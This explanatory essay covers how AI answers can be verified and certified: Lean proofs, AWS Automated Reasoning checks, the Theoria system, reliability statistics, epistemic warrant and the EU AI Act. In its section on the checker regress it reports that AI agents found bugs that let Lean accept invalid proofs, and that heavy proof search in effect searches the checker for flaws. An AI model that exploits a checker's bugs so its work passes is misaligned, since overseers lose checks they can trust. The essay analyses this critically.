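In one exchange, a user asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra Ultra, to translate into Lean a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The user had wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 when x is 0, although the original expression is 1. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so its proof did not confirm the user's argument. In the other exchange, the user's proof was correct, but the chatbot replaced it with a different one.

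The research examples come from OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the written paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code is weaker because it needs m + 5. For example, when m = 0, the paper's lemma could still give a useful bound for an input whose fifth derivative is enormous, but the Lean theorem could not. The other mismatch is in an estimate involving pressure, where the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method.

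Bastounis and colleagues checked both mismatches by hand. They chose their examples to show that the problem exists, so the study gives no error rate. They do not say that OpenAI's written argument is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. The mismatches arise because the model keeps revising its formal proof until Lean accepts it, and Lean accepts any valid proof of the theorem, even one that differs from the written argument. The Lean proof is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether solutions can break down, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma with m + 4 derivatives still has to check the written proof.

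Errors in the statements do more damage. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 checked items. Bastounis and colleagues quote a critic, Jack McCarthy, who examined one of the books. Meta had reported formalising 56% of its target statements, but he could not find one that was accurate. Meta had mostly used other AI models to check whether the translations were faithful.

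### Specification, regress and utility

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Lean had checked 162 of them. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call the release "industrial pollution". In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof. DeMillo and Lipton now raise three objections to relying on machine checks, under the headings of specification, regress and utility.

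Their example of a faulty specification is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has twice as many of each, which gives 4, and a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. Euler had no definition that excluded such shapes, and mathematicians took another century to find one. A machine could have checked every step of his proof without revealing the problem. The objection matters more for new concepts than for a problem like the invariant subspace problem, whose terms have had settled definitions for decades.

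The regress objection is that the checker also needs checking. Lean's kernel is software that may have bugs, as may the compiler and operating system it depends on. DeMillo and Lipton point out that in the summer of 2026, AI agents found flaws that let Lean accept invalid proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. An independent checker called Nanoda missed the errors too. Nanoda was also one of the three checkers used to audit the invariant subspace proof, so passing all three is weaker evidence than passing three fully independent checkers would be. A model that makes millions of attempts to satisfy a checker is also, in effect, searching the checker for bugs.

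But human readers also make mistakes, and they have to fill in steps that the author left out. A bug in a checker matters only if a proof happens to rely on it, while an ordinary paper depends on its readers' attention at every step. Independent programs can also recheck an entire formal proof with little effort, which no group of referees could do for 13 million lines. So a checked proof is still the strongest evidence that a theorem follows from its definitions and axioms.

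The last objection applies even if the specification and the checker are perfect. DeMillo and Lipton argue that an unreadable proof carries a single bit of information, "verified" or "not verified", and that mathematicians get no ideas from it to use elsewhere. This is a good reason to want readable proofs, but it doesn't make the theorem less certain. Some machine-made proofs are also readable. The mathematician Cătălin Badea, for example, has published an explanation of Claude's five-page construction.

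### From a staff handbook to logical rules

Most questions that people put to a chatbot have no formal statement at all. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that tries to supply one for questions about written rules, such as those on insurance or employee benefits. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes how it works:

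1. A company uploads a policy document, and language models turn it into logical rules and a list of variables.
2. The service scores how faithfully the rules represent the document. Staff review the rules and test them on sample questions.
3. When a chatbot answers a user, language models translate the question and the answer into values of the variables.
4. A logic program tests whether those values fit the rules, and the service reports a result such as "valid", "invalid" or "translation ambiguous".

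Only the fourth step is a formal proof. The service doesn't block a bad answer itself, so the company has to decide what to do with each result.

Suppose a company's policy says, "Employees with at least 12 months' continuous service may take ten days' paid carer's leave." Priya joined in June 2025, left when her contract ended in March 2026, and came back in June 2026. In December, she tells the chatbot all this and asks if she can take the leave. It replies that she can, because she started 18 months ago.

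| Step | What the system produces | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule from the policy | If continuous service is at least 12 months, the employee qualifies | Yes |
| Translation of Priya's case | Continuous service is 18 months | No, it is 6 months |
| Logic | 18 is at least 12, so she qualifies | Yes, given the translation |
| Result | Valid | No |

The company could add a variable for breaks between contracts, but another employee might then ask whether unpaid leave counts as a break. No list of variables can anticipate every relevant feature of a case. AWS acknowledges that a "valid" result covers only what the variables capture. For example, a student's claim that a forged doctor's note entitles them to hand in homework late might pass if no variable records whether a note is genuine.

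AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (June 2026) claimed "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses" and "provable assurance through mathematical guarantees". AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (August 2025) gave the same percentage. The guarantee must refer to the logic step, because once the rules and values are fixed, the conclusion either follows or it doesn't. The 99% describes how well the whole check recognises correct answers, which depends on the translation, as AWS's documentation says.

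Neither announcement describes the test questions or gives the share of wrong answers that pass the check. Suppose a chatbot gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the check passes 891 (99%) of the right ones. If five wrong answers also pass, about 0.6% of the approved answers are wrong, but if 50 pass, 5.3% are wrong. The advertised accuracy is compatible with both error rates, and "up to" means some customers may see lower accuracy.

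### Certify the answer or decline

*Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) describes a different approach, which keeps the argument in ordinary language. One language model answers a question, and another rewrites the first model's reasoning as a series of states, each listing what the argument has established so far. Every change from one state to the next must be justified by a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Other models check each step. The system certifies the answer if every step passes. Otherwise it tries to repair the argument, and declines to answer if it can't.

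This format is meant to expose hidden assumptions. In Priya's case, "18 months' continuous service" would have to appear as a separate change, and the judge would find no support for it in what she wrote. But some assumptions are harmless. If a problem asks for the chance that two dice total seven, the answer of one in six assumes fair, six-sided dice. Theoria can accept such an assumption if experts would take it for granted, a published source supports it, and it fully resolves the judge's objection. It then records the assumption, so a reader using different dice can see that the answer doesn't apply.

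Saldivar and Slivinski tested Theoria on 185 difficult questions, mostly in mathematics. The model that proposed the answers, which could search the web, got 155 right (84%). Theoria certified 105 answers, of which 96 (91%) matched the answer key. It declined to certify answers to the other 80 questions, although the proposing model had answered 58 of them correctly. On 65 graduate-level science questions, Theoria certified 34 answers, and 33 were right.

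In the main test, nine certified answers differed from the answer key. A panel of four AI judges agreed with Theoria on two and with the key on one, and found the other six ambiguous. The true error rate may therefore be lower than 9%, but this conclusion also relies on the judgement of language models.

A much simpler method did equally well. Saldivar and Slivinski asked two strong models to rate their confidence in each answer and kept each model's top 105. Of these, 97 were right for one model and 98 for the other. Theoria did better in a separate test on 95 arguments, each with one planted error. It caught 95% of the errors, while a judge that read each argument as a whole caught 83%. Most of the difference came from hidden assumptions. Theoria caught 29 of the 32, and the other judge caught 20. The two did equally well on arithmetic errors.

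A certificate from Theoria is much weaker than one from Lean because Theoria's checkers are language models and the 91% was measured on one set of questions. Saldivar and Slivinski agree that formal proof is better wherever it is possible. They concede that Theoria can misread a question at the start, for example by taking "at most" to mean "at least", and then certify a correct answer to the wrong question. When they kept only the answers that Theoria and both of the other models approved, accuracy rose to 65 out of 67, but nearly two-thirds of the questions went unanswered.

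## Reliability claims for stated users, conditions and dates

A formal proof covers one answer at a time, and most answers can't be formally proved correct. People who run or rely on a service also want to know how often it will go wrong over the next month or year. Engineers have studied this question for decades in the software that runs telephone exchanges, nuclear plants and aircraft.

They define reliability as the probability that a system will work without failure for a stated amount of use under stated conditions. For a chatbot, the amount of use can be a number of requests. If each request fails independently with probability p, the reliability over n requests is

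(1 − p)ⁿ.

A system with a 0.1% chance of failing on each request has a 99% chance of handling ten requests without a failure, a 90% chance of handling 100 and a 37% chance of handling 1,000. A reliability claim needs to state the conditions as well as the failure probability. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) states that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to be explicit.

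### One model, different users

An operational profile is the mix of requests and conditions that a group of users produces. Two groups can see very different failure rates from the same program because one group makes the requests the program fails on much more often. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that engineers should therefore assess a language model's reliability for specified users and conditions of use.

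*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly answered 90.9% of the yes-or-no questions in one reading test, but only 55.2% of the multiple-choice questions in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. The table shows the accuracy that three groups of users would see if their questions resembled those in the tests.

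| Mix of questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% yes-or-no, 10% multiple-choice | 87% | 89% |
| Half of each | 73% | 87% |
| 10% yes-or-no, 90% multiple-choice | 59% | 85% |

People who mostly asked yes-or-no questions would hardly notice a difference between the models. The question mixes are hypothetical because nobody measured what real users ask, and both models are now old.

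Counting faults doesn't measure reliability either. Zhao cites a 1984 study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Fixing 100 of these would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

Difficult benchmarks resemble tests designed to find faults. Zhao compares such tests to a driving lesson, in which the instructor repeats the hardest manoeuvres, and reliability testing to the driving exam. A benchmark score can support a reliability claim only if someone can justify the link between the benchmark's questions and the users' requests.

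Reliability also depends on how a request is written. Zhao describes an experiment in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, altered the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. That model is small and old, but a tester who tries only one tidy version of each request could still miss failures that users encounter.

### Borrowing evidence from related subjects

A developer may have thousands of test results for common requests and very few for rare ones. HIP-LLM, a method proposed by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, fills some of the gaps with results from related subjects. The assessor groups tasks into domains, such as coding and law, and divides each domain into subdomains, such as Python and C++. Results for Python affect the estimate for C++ but not for law. If a subdomain has few results, its estimate depends heavily on results from the rest of its domain,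 while if it has many, its estimate depends mainly on its own. The assessor then weights the estimates by the operational profile and adds them up.

HIP-LLM is Bayesian, so it combines the test results with the assessor's prior beliefs. Because assessors may disagree, it uses a range of prior beliefs and reports the resulting range of conclusions. For example, a prior belief about a coin can be treated as a few imaginary tosses. Suppose the coin then lands heads three times in ten real tosses. If reasonable people might add between one and three imaginary heads and between one and three imaginary tails, their estimates of the probability of heads will range from 4/14 (29%) to 6/14 (43%). After 3,000 heads in 10,000 real tosses, their estimates would all be about 30%.

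In simulations where the true reliability was 58.6%, HIP-LLM and three other Bayesian methods all gave central estimates within two percentage points of the truth. HIP-LLM was not clearly more accurate, but it showed how much prior beliefs mattered when data were scarce.

The results for real models are less convincing. Weighting the test scores by the paper's own operational profile gives GPT-4o an accuracy of about 68%, the lowest of the four models. Yet the paper reports 80–87% for all four and ranks GPT-4o second. HIP-LLM also assumes that tasks are independent, which is plausible if each one starts in a new chat but not if the model uses information from earlier conversations.

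### A test that a billing assistant fails

Zhao's main example is a chatbot that answers customers' questions about billing disputes. A severe failure might be giving materially wrong advice, disclosing private account details or falsely reporting that the dispute is settled. The company requires 95% confidence that severe failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of conversations before it will accept the chatbot.

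Suppose the chatbot fails in 12 of 667 independent conversations. Its estimated failure rate is about 1.8%, with a 95% upper bound of about 2.9%. It doesn't pass, because the true rate could still be above the 2.5% limit, though the result doesn't show that it is. If failures continued at the same rate, the company would need about 1,500 conversations in total to bring the upper bound below 2.5%.

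These numbers are invented, and Zhao presents the approach as a research agenda that nobody has yet tested as a whole. Its main advantage is that the company must define a conversation, a severe failure and an acceptable rate before it sees the results.

### 3,000 requests without a failure

If a system handles n independent requests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. For 3,000 requests, the bound is about 0.1%, and a system with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. A single failure in 3,000 requests would raise the bound to about 0.16%. Checking Pieces Technologies' claimed rate of one severe error in 100,000 summaries would take about 300,000 summaries without a severe error.

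The bound depends on three conditions:

- The requests are independent. If 300 customers each made ten requests, and each customer's requests all succeeded or failed together, the test would contain only 300 independent results. The bound would then be about 1%.
- The requests are representative. If 5% of real requests are of a kind that the test left out, all of those could fail, and the overall failure rate could exceed 5%.
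- The grader recognises failures. A grader who misses half of them at random doubles the bound to about 0.2%.

Nobody can be certain that all three hold. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) observe in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that claims about safety or reliability can rarely be made with certainty. The 95% accounts for bad luck in sampling, but not for doubts about the test itself.

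### Why testing can't support extremely low rates

Some systems need failure rates far below 0.1%. The best-known requirement for critical equipment in civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this target is not absurdly strict, since it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

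They then ask what an observer can conclude from a test without failures. If the observer starts with no idea how reliable the system is and watches it work for t₀ hours, the probability that it will work for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. By the same reasoning, 3,000 successful requests give only about an even chance that the next 3,000 will all succeed. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to see a billion hours without failure, which would take about 114,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

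Strong evidence from other sources could reduce the amount of testing needed, but such evidence is hard to find. Suppose a company has used the same development method for ten products and all ten met their targets. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who began with no opinion of the method should give the next product an 11/12, or about 92%, chance of meeting its target, which is far too low for an aircraft. A formal proof can help, but it applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real one.

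In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) correct readers who had credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can afford. They add that as computers have made testing cheaper, doubts about the test equipment and the grader have become more important. These doubts are especially relevant to chatbots. A developer could test one on a million requests, but an outdated rule in the answer key could make all million results misleading in the same way.

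### How a claim expires

A reliability claim can stop being valid even if the test was perfect. Zhao treats the tested service as the model together with its hidden instructions, search system, filters and settings. Changing any of these can change the failure rate. An updated model might be better on average but fail on requests that the old one handled well, so the earlier results can't be assumed to apply to it.

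New users can also raise a system's error rate. Suppose a benefits assistant gives wrong answers to 0.1% of employees and 3% of self-employed people. If 1% of its users are self-employed, its overall error rate is about 0.13%. If an advertising campaign raises their share to 30%, the error rate rises to almost 1%, although the assistant hasn't changed.

A reliability claim can also become invalid when a fact changes. If 8% of requests depend on a payment rate that rises on 1 April, and the assistant keeps quoting the old rate, its error rate will increase by about eight percentage points that day. Zhao therefore recommends giving every claim a review date and a list of changes that require an earlier review.

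### Recommendations with no right answer to check

Some requests have no agreed right answer. For example, good advisers could disagree about whether a user should appeal against a decision or submit a new claim. For such requests, Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose asking how widely a recommendation is supported, which they call its epistemic warrant, rather than whether it is correct. They estimate it by changing a question, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students, and checking whether the model's recommendation changes.

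| Test | Change to the question | Result if the recommendation changes |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | None, as the model answers the same question again | No warrant |
| T1 | Same decision in a different form, such as with the options swapped | No warrant |
| T2 | A narrower case, such as engineering students | Conditional warrant |
| T3 | A broader or related case, such as high-school students | Basic warrant |

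A recommendation's category depends on the first test it fails, and a recommendation that passes all four has strong warrant. A "reliance certificate" records how many variants the researchers tried in each test and how many changed the recommendation. This can show users what they still need to find out. If a recommendation has conditional warrant, for example, they should check which narrower case applies to them.

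Since warrant can't be observed directly, Vardi and Sedoc looked for indirect evidence that the certificates measure it. They ran seven models on 100 questions and asked people to choose between the same options, collecting about 21 answers per question. For six of the seven models, people agreed with one another significantly more on questions where the model's recommendation had stronger warrant. The correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

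In another test, subject experts wrote or reviewed 40 questions and assigned each a category in advance. The certificates matched the experts' category in 30% to 60% of cases, depending on the model. The certificates also differed from the models' stated confidence. Two models gave their confidence as 100% on whether a musician should sell 100 tickets at a 100-seat venue or 750 at a 1,000-seat venue, but changed their recommendation when asked again.

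However, agreement between people isn't the same as truth. When 22 people were asked whether coal or solar power has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy, they split 14 to 8. A model could answer correctly every time and still disagree with many of them.

Stability doesn't establish correctness either, as Wu, Jiang and Aragam found with factual questions. Vardi and Sedoc warn that a "stubborn" model could receive strong warrant for every recommendation. A certificate also covers only the variants that someone tried. If eight randomly chosen narrower cases all leave the recommendation unchanged, the share of such cases that would change it could be as high as 31% (95% upper bound).

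### What official texts ask for

The AI Act's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems in the European Union to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. Under *Recital 74*, the system's intended purpose determines what level is appropriate.

These duties don't apply until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that an amending law delayed them in July 2026. One reason, according to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), was that technical standards were late. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility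 for benefits, so an assistant that only explains the rules might not count as high-risk.

Article 15 doesn't set a minimum accuracy or specify who should grade the answers. It also doesn't require a provider to report a margin of error or give separate results for different groups of users. A provider could declare "95% accuracy" without revealing that the figure came from easy questions. The Act directs the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement, which could fill some of these gaps.

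In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines validation as confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. Under these definitions, which are close to those engineers use, a claim needs a stated use, period and conditions. But NIST leaves developers to choose the requirements, the conditions and an acceptable failure rate.

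### A reliability statement for a benefits assistant

Suppose a charity has built a chatbot that answers questions about housing and carers' benefits. In November 2026, the charity took a random sample of 3,750 real questions, each from a different person. The chatbot answered 3,000 and declined to answer the other 750. Two experienced advisers found 60 wrong answers, none severe. The charity could publish this statement.

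| Element | What the charity promises or reports |
|---|---|
| Scope | General questions about housing and carers' benefits, excluding decisions on individual claims |
| Users | Adults in one city who ask in English through the charity's website |
| Date of sources | Official rules in force on 1 November 2026 |
| Grader | Two benefits advisers, who caught 180 of 200 errors planted to test them |
| Error rate | 2.0% of definite answers, with a 95% interval of 1.5% to 2.6% |
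| Coverage | 80% of questions, with the rest passed to a human adviser |
| Severe errors | None found in 3,000 answers, giving a 95% upper bound of 0.1% |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or earlier if the rules, the software or the mix of users changes |
| Remedy | An adviser contacts anyone known to have received a severely wrong answer and helps them recover lost money |

A severe error is one that could make someone lose a payment or miss a deadline. The charity should also state that the advisers missed 10% of the planted errors. If they missed real errors at the same rate, the true error rate would be about 2.2% and the upper bound on severe errors about 0.11%.

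The figures are averages, so they could hide a problem in a small group. If only 60 of the answers went to refugees and none was severely wrong, the upper bound on the severe error rate for refugees would be about 5%, not 0.1%. The charity could publish that bound or test more questions from refugees.

The next table shows what the charity could claim with different kinds of evidence. These claims would replace "hallucination-free", a term legal research companies have used for their citations and the charity might be tempted to use too.

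| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| 60 wrong answers among 3,000 | "About 2% of answers were wrong in our November test" |
| No severe errors among 3,000 | "We are 95% confident that fewer than about one answer in 1,000 is severely wrong, for these users and rules" |
| A program that opens every link before the user sees it | "Every link opened when we checked it" |
| A formal check of the eligibility calculation | "This result follows from the rules and details entered" |
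| A recommendation that stayed the same in every variant | "The recommendation did not change in our tests" |

None of this evidence supports the claim "hallucination-free", and the 60 wrong answers contradict it if any of them present false statements as fact. Even if the advisers had found no errors, the charity could report only that they found none in 3,000 answers, along with the upper bound on the error rate.

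The remedy matters because even a low error rate can affect many people. If the assistant gives 20,000 answers before the statement expires, a severe error rate of 0.1% would mean 20 severely wrong answers. The charity can't identify in advance who will receive them, so it needs to keep records of the assistant's answers and make it easy for users to report mistakes.
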